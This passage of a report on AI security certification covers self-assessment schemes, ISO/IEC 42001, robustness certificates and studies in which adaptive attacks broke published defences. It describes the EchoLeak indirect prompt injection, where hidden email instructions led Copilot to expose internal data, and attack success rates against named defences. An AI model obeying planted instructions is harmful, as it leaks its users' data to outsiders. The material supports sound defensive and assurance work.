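Certified firms would then make 79% fewer claims, almost exactly what the NCSC found. But this assumes that careful firms are heavily concentrated among the certified ones. If 60% of certified firms and 40% of the others were careful, the gap would be only 28%. Selection could therefore explain some or nearly all of the insurance result, and the claims data alone are not enough to tell which.

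DSIT's evaluators surveyed 606 organisations that held a certificate or had let one lapse, and 516 that had never had one. Certified organisations thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place anyway. The evaluators concluded that these organisations may have been more inclined towards security from the start, or overconfident. However, 35% said they first applied mainly because government contracts required it. Their decision was not purely voluntary, but firms that bid for sensitive government work may already be more careful than most.

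Much of the other evidence in the evaluation is opinion. For example, 91% of certified organisations said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected. Organisations that had never held a certificate were about as confident in their own security, so confidence is a poor guide to who is secure. Only 8% of certified organisations had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage the risk from suppliers, and 57% found it too hard to tell. Some interviewees said that applying had exposed weaknesses they had not known about. This is better evidence that the process itself can help, but it comes from a small number of interviews.

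NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describes a case that avoids part of the selection problem. A large wealth management company asked all of the more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to get the Plus certificate, so the careful ones could not select themselves. Security incidents fell by about 80%. However, there was no comparison group, so some of the fall may have had other causes, and the NCSC has an interest in the scheme's success. Plus also includes hands-on testing, and the basic level might have achieved less.

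In a fairer test, a buyer with thousands of suppliers would require the certificate from a randomly chosen half in the first year and from the rest in the second. Comparing the two halves during the first year would show the effect of the requirement.

### A declared score of 104 and a later score of −142

US defence suppliers that handle sensitive but unclassified military information must, under their contracts, meet a longer list of 110 security requirements, set out in a NIST document called SP 800-171. Each supplier works out its own score and enters it in a Department of Defense database. Scores range from −203 to 110, so each missing requirement lowers the score by nearly three points on average.

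In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. According to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*, the company had not implemented 78% of the requirements, or about 86 of the 110. MORSECORP did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

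The company paid $4.6 million in March 2025 to settle the case, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The government had relied on the False Claims Act, which prohibits false claims for public money and allows a private person to sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. The whistleblower in this case received $851,000. The company accepted responsibility for the facts about its scores and its missing controls. The announcement mentions no theft of data, so a supplier can be liable for a false statement about its security even if nobody has attacked it.

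The SP 800-171 requirements are much more precise than most of EN 304 223, yet the company's declared score was still wrong by 246 points on a 313-point scale. Their precision did allow a consultant to work out a second score and show how far off the first one was.

This case involves one company and came to light through a lawsuit, so it doesn't show how inaccurate the typical score is. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 302 contractors. The average score they gave themselves rose from 33 to 51 in a year, while the proportion who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%. CyberSheath, which published the survey, sells compliance services to these contractors and benefits if they doubt their scores.

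With an average score of 51, many firms are also admitting that they do not comply. The average is 59 points below a perfect score, or about 20 of the 110 requirements missing, based on the average number of points deducted per requirement. A scale may encourage more honesty than a yes-or-no declaration, because a firm can report partial compliance. The Department of Defense could show how accurate the scores are by publishing its own assessment results beside the scores the same firms declared.

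### How far the penalty deters

The settlement was the ninth over cyber security under an initiative the Justice Department announced in 2021, and the third about SP 800-171, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). Nine settlements in about four years is few for an industry with many thousands of suppliers, so most false scores probably go unpunished.

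By a rough calculation, the government would have to catch more than about 17% of the firms that cheat to make cheating unprofitable on average. The contractors surveyed in 2026 spent an average of $155,204 a year on complying. A firm that avoided this for five years, about as long as MORSECORP went without fully implementing the requirements, would save about $776,000, which is about 17% of the loss if being caught costs $4.6 million. Legal fees and lost contracts would lower that threshold. Many firms will comply without doing this sum, either because they take security seriously or because they underestimate what a false score could save them.

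The False Claims Act can discourage contractors from seeking outside assessments. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the MORSECORP case as the first such settlement to rest on a contractor's failure to update its score after an outside assessment had produced a lower one. MORSECORP's position became much worse once it had the consultant's result, so a cynical firm might decide never to hire a consultant. The Act limits this strategy by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but proving that a firm avoided finding out is harder than producing a report that it ignored.

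### The move to outside assessors and its suspension

The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check contractors' security claims. Attackers had targeted contractors' networks to reach military information, and the department had relied mostly on contractors' word that they were protecting it. In Phase I, contractors continued to assess themselves. Independent assessment firms would have verified compliance in Phase II, which was due to begin on 10 November 2026.

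On 13 July 2026 the department, by then renamed the Department of War, suspended Phase II. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributed the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" and cited reports that the programme was driving innovative companies out of the defence market. Contractors must still protect the information, and the self-assessment rules remain. The department said that, while a task force reviewed the programme, it would enforce SP 800-171 through self-assessments and selected assessments by government staff.

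The evidence on cost is mixed. In the survey that Poireault reports, 53% of contractors called their compliance budget about right and 24% called it more than enough. But the survey could not include companies that had already left the market because of the cost, so it has the same selection problem as the insurance figures. Among the contractors surveyed, 90% favoured a legal minimum for cyber security, though 74% wanted it to be easier to implement.

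The department received more than 1,100 responses when it asked industry for comments, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Over half supported the suspension. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the programme should rely less on assessments at a single point in time. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessment firms and so has an interest in outside verification, defended it. It also accepted that the reform should reduce "inconsistent conformity interpretations". If trained assessors disagree about 110 written requirements, assessors working from EN 304 223 will probably disagree more.

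By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The November start date appears to have passed with the suspension still in place. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*, a briefing for contractors, points out that the programme now depends more on the accuracy of self-assessments, because each signed score is a statement to the government. The department has therefore returned to self-assessment, whose weaknesses led it to create CMMC, with the False Claims Act and a few government inspections as the main safeguards.

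Cost was a foreseeable problem. Four months before the suspension, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, had recommended that the department identify outside factors that could significantly affect the programme and plan for them, and the department agreed. Any AI scheme that requires specialists to test every small organisation's chatbot will face the same cost problem, since these specialists are scarcer than ordinary security auditors.

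### The software suppliers' form

The US government also tried self-assessment for the software it buys. Following a 2021 executive order, NIST published secure development practices. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, then told agencies to get a signed statement from each supplier that it followed NIST's guidance (Davis Wright Tremaine, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*, 2026). The standard form for these statements was approved in March 2024.

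OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. In its memorandum, quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), OMB called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. OMB also said the policy had diverted agencies from setting requirements suited to their own needs and had neglected the threat from insecure hardware. Each agency now decides what assurance to ask for.

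The first objection is the usual one to checkbox compliance. "Unproven" is fair, but the form had been in use for less than two years, too short a time to show whether suppliers that signed it produced safer software. "Burdensome" is more doubtful. Lipner wrote *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* for SAFECode, an industry body he directs, and says its members did not find the form especially burdensome. Any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the practices and have the records to show it. His main concern was that the form covered only some of NIST's practices.

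Lipner's defence also shows how little a buyer could learn from the form. Good and bad suppliers could both sign it easily, because no outsider had to examine the software. The form could separate the two groups only if bad suppliers were afraid to sign, which depended on how likely they thought an investigation was. A supplier that lied to a federal agency might have faced a case like MORSECORP's, but an investigator would have found it harder to show that its development practices fell short of broad guidance than to recalculate a score.

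### Precise controls, outside checks and penalties

Cyber Essentials and the two US schemes differ in what they required, who checked the answers and the possible consequences of a false answer. The table compares them with EN 304 223.

| Scheme | What the organisation declares | Outside check | Likely cost of a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | Five technical controls | A reviewer reads every application; at Plus level an assessor also tests a sample of equipment | Mainly lost business, since buyers ask for the certificate |
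| SP 800-171 self-scoring | A score against 110 requirements | Government staff assess some firms | Repayment and damages under the False Claims Act |
| Software suppliers' form (withdrawn) | That it follows secure development practices | None required | Possibly the same Act |
| EN 304 223 | Conformity to 49 requirements, some precise and some broad | None required | None in the standard; a contract could add one |

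An outside check seems to matter most. The score of 104 stood for a year and a half until somebody independent checked the same requirements, even though the False Claims Act was in force throughout. The penalty afterwards gave a whistleblower a reason to come forward and other contractors a reason to re-examine their scores. Precise requirements made both the check and the penalty possible. This judgement rests on a few cases, because no government has compared schemes that differ in only one feature.

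EN 304 223 most resembles the withdrawn software form. A few of its requirements, such as publishing a disclosure policy, are about as precise as the Cyber Essentials controls, but the requirement to withstand attacks is not. The UK code is imprecise in the same places, and the NCSC wrote its principles only as advice.

A buyer can supply part of what is missing through its contract. A council could require independent testing of the supplier's system and a refund if the supplier's declaration is false. Nobody has such a contract with the council over its own chatbot. Residents do not pay for the service because of the council's declaration, so they could not demand a refund if it were false. The False Claims Act would not help residents of an American city in the same position, because the city would not be claiming federal money by describing its chatbot to them.

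Even a strong penalty works only if an investigator can show that somebody broke the requirement. The Justice Department could point to a score of 104, a consultant's score of −142 and 11 months in which MORSECORP corrected nothing. But suppose a supplier declares that its chatbot can "withstand adversarial AI attacks" and a user then gets it to reveal a customer's address. The supplier can reply that it designed the system to withstand attacks and that no system withstands all of them. An investigator would struggle to prove that the declaration was false when the supplier signed it, let alone that the supplier knew.

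## ISO/IEC 42001 and other certificates now held for AI products

EN 304 223 does not require an outside examiner, but companies that sell AI products can already obtain independent certificates under other standards. Microsoft, for example, advertises certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for organisations that provide or use AI. The certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, so buyers who worry about attacks need to know how reliably good management indicates a secure product.

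### What the auditors check

Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* describes an AI management system as the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to develop, provide or use AI responsibly. To earn a certificate, an organisation must set up such a system, run it and keep improving it. Auditors from a certification body check this by reading its records and interviewing its staff. They usually return for a lighter check each year and a full audit every third year. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certification bodies.

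Suppose the council in the earlier example applied for a certificate for its enquiry service. The auditors would check that someone had assessed the chatbot's risks, that a named manager had accepted the remaining ones and that the council reviewed the assessment on schedule. If the risk register recorded that a neighbour could plant instructions in a letter of objection, and the manager had accepted that risk, the auditors could be satisfied even though the attack would work. The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a minimum level of resistance to attack for models.

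The certificate could still be useful. A working management system would include a procedure for events such as the supplier's change of model in June, and an auditor could ask how the council handled the last one. An organisation that an outsider audits every year is also less likely to forget a chatbot that nobody has tested since its launch.

It is unclear how many ISO/IEC 42001 certificates exist, or how many belong to organisations that only use AI built by others. Microsoft has called its Copilot assistant one of the few AI products in the world with a certificate. By July 2025 Microsoft had also obtained certification for Azure AI Foundry Models, through which customers rent models, and for an assistant for security staff. Although the standard is also open to organisations that only use AI, vendors probably hold most of the certificates, because they can spread the cost of an audit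 over thousands of customers. A council certifying a single service would bear the whole cost itself.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot and the EchoLeak flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, and draws on the customer's own emails and files. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*, Bell (2025) announced on 25 March that Copilot and the related Copilot Chat had received the certificate. Mastermind, a certification body accredited by the International Accreditation Service, issued it. Microsoft had also brought in the accountancy firm EY to assess Copilot against the standard and improve its practices, a role closer to consulting than certification.

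Bell accurately described the certificate as confirmation that a third party had validated how Microsoft manages the risks of developing and running Copilot. He added that it would help customers show their commitment to AI "developed responsibly", which a hurried buyer could mistake for a judgement on Copilot itself.

At that time Microsoft knew of a serious flaw in Copilot that it had not yet fixed. The security company Aim Security had found it, named it EchoLeak and reported it in January. Goldman (2025) explains in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that an outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. Copilot read incoming email in the background, so it could follow the instructions and expose internal information without the employee clicking on anything. This was indirect prompt injection, the same kind of attack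 as the planted letter in the council's case files.

| Date | Certificate | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | | Aim finds the flaw and reports it to Microsoft |
| 25 March 2025 | Microsoft announces certification | |
| April 2025 | | Microsoft attempts a fix |
| May 2025 | | Microsoft discovers further problems around the flaw |
| 11 June 2025 | | Aim publishes its findings after the final fix |
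| March 2026 | Auditors find no non-conformities | |

Microsoft rated the flaw critical but said nobody had exploited it, according to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. The company fixed the service on its side, so customers had nothing to install, and it promised further layers of defence. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that AI agents remain vulnerable after these repairs because they handle trusted and untrusted text together. He thought a lasting fix would need a new design. Aim sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits from such warnings, but the NCSC has reached a similar view independently.

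Mastermind's auditors could properly have issued the certificate even if they had known about EchoLeak, because a company can manage its risks well and still have an unfixed flaw. The certificate therefore gave buyers almost no evidence about whether Copilot had such a flaw.

The five months Microsoft took to fix the flaw are more relevant to the certificate, since handling a reported problem is a matter of management. Gruss called that very long for a flaw of this kind. He said this was partly because Microsoft had to involve the right teams and teach them about a new type of attack. But Microsoft took the report seriously, kept working when its first fix proved incomplete, and finished before the details became public. A buyer could reasonably see this as a sound process coping with an unfamiliar problem.

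### The second audit and the customer's part

The March 2026 audit recorded no non-conformities and no suggested improvements, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. It covered areas such as governance, risk assessment, human oversight and supplier management. Microsoft called the result a recertification, but Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* calls it a surveillance audit, the usual name for the lighter yearly check.

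A perfect result may mean that the management system is excellent or that the auditors were easy to satisfy. Buyers could tell which more easily if certification bodies published how often their audits find faults. Flaws in the product continued to appear in the same year. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes one that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information through Copilot, and *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* describes another. Microsoft had fixed both by the time it described them.

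Between the two audits, Microsoft made GPT-5 Copilot's default model, offered Anthropic's Claude models as an option, and added Copilot Studio to the certified management system. The certificate did not lapse when the models changed, because it did not cover a particular model. This avoids the delays that FIPS 140 causes for updates, but customers cannot use the certificate as evidence about the model their staff currently use.

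Collab365 points out that the certificate also does not cover a customer's content, permissions or use of agents. Copilot can reach the files that the employee using it can reach, so an attack like EchoLeak would do far more damage in an organisation where everyone can open the personnel folder. Microsoft offers tools for finding and closing such gaps, but the customer has to use them. Microsoft allows a customer seeking its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to use Copilot's certificate as part of its evidence, but the customer must still hire an assessor to examine its own controls and how it has set up Copilot.

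### Why prompt injection may never go away

The NCSC warned in August 2023 that no failsafe measure could remove the risk of prompt injection (Martin R, *Thinking about the security of AI systems*). Its fuller explanation, David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), compares the attack with an older one on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field, such as one for a surname, and the database carries it out. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending their own command separately from the surname, so that the database never treats the surname as a command.

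A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the developer's instructions and the outsider's text as one sequence and predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the untrusted text or training the model to give it less weight. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, sees both methods as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology does not make. He concludes that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection was, and advises buyers to beware of products whose makers claim to "stop" it.

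His argument rests on how current models work, and he gives no measurements of how often attacks succeed. Better training might make success rare, and a future design might separate instructions from data. A low success rate would still be a problem when an attacker can try many times. Suppose each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success and the attempts are independent. An attacker who emails 1,000 employees then has this chance of succeeding at least once:

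1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If somebody notices the failed attempts and stops the attacker after 20 emails, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 2%. David C recommends such monitoring because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. An organisation could conform to EN 304 223 without this monitoring, although it accounts for most of the reduction in risk in this example.

David C also recommends ordinary software limits on what the system can do once an attacker has misled the model. One such rule gives the model only an outsider's permissions while it works on that outsider's text. Strictly applied to an email assistant, this rule would have prevented the harm from EchoLeak, because a stranger's email could not have led the assistant to internal files. It would also make the assistant much less useful, since people want it to use those same files when answering a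 stranger's email. Vendors and customers who keep that function accept some risk. Where the remaining risk is intolerable, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

### What an honest certifier could write

If the NCSC is right, no certifier can truthfully state that a product built on a current language model is immune to prompt injection. A certifier could instead certify limits around the model, for example that the assistant cannot send anything outside the organisation without an employee's approval, whatever the model produces. An assessor can check this in the program and its settings, and two assessors should reach the same answer.

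The certifier could also report a test. If its testers made 3,000 independent attempts to plant instructions in emails to a named version of the assistant and none succeeded, it could say with 95% confidence that the success rate of such attempts was below about one in 1,000. A persistent attacker could still get through at that rate, or might use a method that the testers did not try, so the certificate would have to describe the methods tested as well as the numbers of attempts and successes.

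A vendor might prefer ISO/IEC 42001, which lets it advertise an unqualified pass, to a security certificate that states a remaining risk. Buyers could change this by asking for such security certificates in their tenders.

### SOC 2 reports and newer AI certificates

Many technology suppliers offer buyers a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. Lazzarotti explains in *The Delve Scandal* that these reports evaluate an organisation's internal controls over security, availability and privacy. An accountant examines the controls that the supplier describes and gives an opinion on them. The result is not a certification, as a vice-president of the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, explains in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (Journal of Accountancy). The buyer has to read which controls the accountant tested and which failed. For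 an AI product, the buyer should also check that the report covers the AI service, since it may cover only the supplier's older products.

Other certificates deal with AI more directly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs a public registry of suppliers' security documents and has added a scheme called STAR for AI. According to *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Vaiti, 2025), Level 2 combines an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with the alliance's own AI transparency documents. Microsoft was among the first companies to reach it. The registry makes it easier for a small buyer to compare suppliers. However, the independent part of the assessment is still an audit of the supplier's management, so a STAR listing does not show that a competent tester has tried to attack the product.

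### The accusations against Delve

Certificates and reports are only useful if somebody has done the checks behind them. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells software to automate compliance work, of faking much of that work. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* summarises allegations that Delve generated identical audit reports, fabricated evidence of security controls and passed certification work to unaccredited firms overseas. Several customers said they were moving to competitors.

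Delve disputed the claims and attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. In a video on 3 April, its founders called the claims a "coordinated smear campaign" by a malicious actor and said the accusations relied on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, according to The Tech (2026). By then, the start-up investor Y Combinator had parted ways with the company. That does not show the accusations were true, and it is unclear whether any court or regulator has since ruled on them.

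LiteLLM, an open-source project that helps programmers connect their software to language models, was one of Delve's customers. In March 2026 a user discovered malware in it, only because a bug in the malware shut down his computer. The developers probably caught it within hours. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM, an AI project hit by malware* (2026) reports that LiteLLM's website still displayed SOC 2 and ISO 27001 on 25 March, and that the project had used Delve for both.

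The LiteLLM incident does not support the accusations against Delve, because attackers can also get malware into a company that honest auditors have examined. It does show that people who download software can learn little from a badge. TechCrunch described SOC 2 as a certification, a mistake that the AICPA warns against.

Delve's explanation about templates could plausibly account for similar wording, since auditors who test similar companies against the same criteria will write similar reports. But their test results should differ. If honest auditors found at least one failed control in half of the small companies they examined, the chance that 20 independent reports would all record no failure would be 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A large buyer with reports from many suppliers could compare their results in this way without any knowledge of AI.

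Accounting firms in the AICPA's programme must have a peer review every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A firm that issued ten SOC 2 reports a week would produce about 1,500 between reviews, so a careless firm could issue many unreliable reports before a reviewer examined its work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the AICPA's guidance for reviewers as firms take on more SOC 2 work. The AICPA has separately warned accountants about the ethical risks of business arrangements with the makers of compliance software. An accountant who depends on such a company for clients has a strong reason not to fail them, as do the laboratories that vendors choose under the Common Criteria.

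### A proposal for graded audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose much deeper inspections of the companies that build the most capable models. Independent auditors would verify these companies' safety and security claims using confidential information, such as the workings of the models, training records and staff interviews. They would also examine how a company makes decisions, because testing a model in isolation misses risks that arise elsewhere in the organisation.

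The proposal uses four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence an audit justifies. At Level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI no more than about a year behind the best. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more confidential information, so they rely less on the company's word. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

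The higher of these levels also require a wider examination, so a company could not earn one by submitting only its safest product. Under the Common Criteria, by contrast, a vendor can choose a narrow target and have it examined at a high level. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own tests and measures, which would address the weakness in ETSI's continuous auditing, where the organisation sets its own thresholds.

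The proposal's remedies for conflicts of interest include standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and an official body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Several of the 48 listed contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from the proposal. The call for outside oversight eases that concern somewhat, because it would make the auditors' own work harder.

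A deploying organisation would benefit only indirectly. If the council's supplier passed a Level 2 audit, that would give the council better evidence for its due diligence than a self-declaration. But the audit would not cover what the council had added to the model, and the council would probably see only a summary, since Brundage and colleagues expect companies to keep full reports for their boards, executives and sometimes regulators.

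The rule on expiry is the most useful part for the council. Brundage and colleagues argue that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, so auditors should state the conditions it depends on, and it should lapse automatically when they change. The council could adopt this rule at almost no cost. Its declaration would then lapse whenever the supplier replaced the model, and nobody would have to decide whether to suspend it.

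### Audit methods still on the to-do list

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research which work would do most for AI security. The experts ranked new protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance. They evidently do not think existing methods are good enough, three years after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared. Specifications for thorough red teaming came second on a separate list of the most cost-effective projects.

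The authors disclose a conflict of interest. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming and audits to AI developers and could gain customers if governments followed the advice. RAND, the research institute where several of the others work, told its independent reviewers about the conflict and asked them to look for bias. The rankings reflect the opinions of a small group, so their exact order means little.

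Two of the priorities would help deploying organisations more than the frontier audits would. A published specification for red teaming would let the council write into a contract what a tester must attempt and record, even though nobody on its staff could design the test. It would also make quotations from the few competent testers easier to compare. The third most important priority was a framework for the permissions organisations give AI agents, with rules that auditors can check. That would suit the council, whose generalists can already check many of their chatbot's permissions.

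## Robustness certificates and defences that passed their own tests

A specification for red teaming would tell testers what to attempt, but a better attacker might still succeed where a competent tester failed. For one narrow kind of attack, researchers can prove whether a better attacker could succeed.

### A guarantee against small changes to a picture

Randomised smoothing guarantees that no change to a picture below a certain size will alter the label that an image classifier gives it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version that later work builds on. The procedure adds random noise, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, to many copies of the picture. The original classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the answer. An attacker's small change makes little difference to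 copies that already contain much larger random changes.

The answer is guaranteed to stay the same for any change smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

- R is the certified radius. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the picture's values, each of which runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness).
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, which measures how strong it is.
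- p_A is the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B is the same probability for the runner-up.
- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and the classifier gives the winning label to 90% of noisy copies and the runner-up to the other 10%. Then

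R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The proof is based on the least robust classifier that could have produced those votes. With two labels, a change of size d can cut the winner's share to no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. A change of size 0.3 would leave the winner with at least 75% of the votes. A change of size 0.64 could cut its share to 50%, and the answer could flip. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

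A radius of 0.64 is small. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and an attacker who spread the change evenly could alter each by 0.64/√150,528 ≈ 0.0017. Computers usually store brightness in 255 steps, so this is about 0.4 of a step. An attacker who changed only 1,000 values could move each by about five steps.

### How many pictures get a certificate

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that no change within a given radius will alter the label. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used an image-generating model to remove the noise from each noisy copy before classifying it, which raised these figures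 to 71.1% and 54.3%. That still left 29% of the photographs mislabelled or without a guarantee at the smaller radius.

More noise allows larger radii but makes the classifier less accurate. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) tested the 2022 method at two noise levels. Raising σ from 0.5 to 1.0 cut its ordinary accuracy from 74.4% to 56.0% but increased the share of photographs it certified at radius 2.0 from zero to 24%. The paper's own method, which chooses the noise level separately for each photograph, certified 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at 1.0.

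An organisation cannot usefully apply this procedure to every classifier it buys. The theorem holds for any classifier, but one that has never seen noisy pictures votes almost at random, so its certified radii are tiny. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) measured 0.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 for such a model and 45.4% for one trained on noise in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. The 2022 method avoids retraining by adding the clean-up model.

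Each certificate also applies to only one picture. Lin and colleagues needed about 123 seconds on a data-centre processor to certify one ImageNet photograph from 100,000 noisy copies. A service that certified 10,000 pictures a day this way would need about 14 such processors running around the clock. Their own method takes 11 seconds, but it replaces most of the voting with an approximation of how the classifier would vote, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that approximation is.

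The ordinary method also has a small chance of issuing a wrong certificate, because it estimates the vote shares from a sample. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method without this error, gives the rate of wrong certificates as typically below 0.1% and argues that even this is too high for critical uses. For most buyers, this error matters less than the kind of change the certificate covers.

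### A true certificate on a wrong answer

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered pictures so that a smoothed classifier mislabelled them, though they still looked natural to a person. The classifier also issued certificates for the wrong labels, which the researchers called "spoofed" certificates. One altered photograph received a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original.

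The theorem guarantees only that pictures within the radius get the same label as the submitted one, and they did. But the researchers had changed the original picture by much more than the radius, in a way that people hardly notice, so the submitted picture was surrounded by others with the same wrong label. Ghiasi and colleagues accept that such a certificate is "technically correct".

The attack had mixed results. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, the altered versions had larger average radii than the originals at all four noise levels (0.65 against 0.47 at σ = 0.5, for example). On ImageNet the two were almost equal at the lowest noise level, but at σ = 0.5 the altered versions averaged 0.38 and the originals 0.61. To save computing time, the researchers tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for each ImageNet photograph, so a more thorough attacker might do better. A user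 could reject pictures with small radii, but would also reject many unaltered ones.

*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) points out that a certificate does not show whether a picture is clean or altered. It also reports that attacks using the certificates found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks. An organisation that displays the certified radius beside each answer may therefore be helping attackers.

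The theorem is even less useful for the council's chatbot, because it measures change as a distance between lists of numbers. That suits faint alterations to a photograph, but a neighbour who plants an instruction in a letter of objection adds whole sentences, and adding the single word "not" can reverse a letter's meaning. A buyer who reads "certifiably robust" should ask which changes the proof covers and whether a real attacker would keep to them.

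### Twelve defences and the attackers who studied them

Developers who have no proof that a defence works usually attack it themselves and report how rarely they succeed. They often use a fixed list of known attacks, or a general attack program that takes no account of the defence. But a real attacker can study the defence first and design an attack to defeat it, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

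This has been a problem for image classifiers for years. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that variants of known, simple attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences, and cite re-evaluations from 2017, 2018 and 2020. They found the same weakness in twelve defences for language models, which were meant to stop prompt injection or jailbreaks (where users get a model to produce content that its developer forbids).

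| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the model's instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector that screens text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
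| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

Most of these defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, for example, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks, and the researchers raised the success rate to 96%. A good score on such a test is very weak evidence that a defence works, because defences that do not work also score well (see the arithmetic in the opening section).

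The researchers gave their attacks generous computing power and, in some cases, feedback on how close each attempt had come, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much it would cost a criminal to break it. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences with limited feedback. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them. Skilled, patient people may therefore be a greater danger than automated search with a lot of computing power.

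Several of the researchers worked for Google DeepMind, and one of the broken defences, Model Armor, is a Google product, so they were not only criticising competitors. They still see some value in detectors, which can stop unsophisticated attackers. The sample of twelve does not show that every defence fails, but other tests had similar results. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight defences against indirect prompt injection that they tried in 2025, each more than half the time. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (November 2026) also concludes that fixed tests overstate protection. Its adaptive attacker found 664 successful attacks on defended models.

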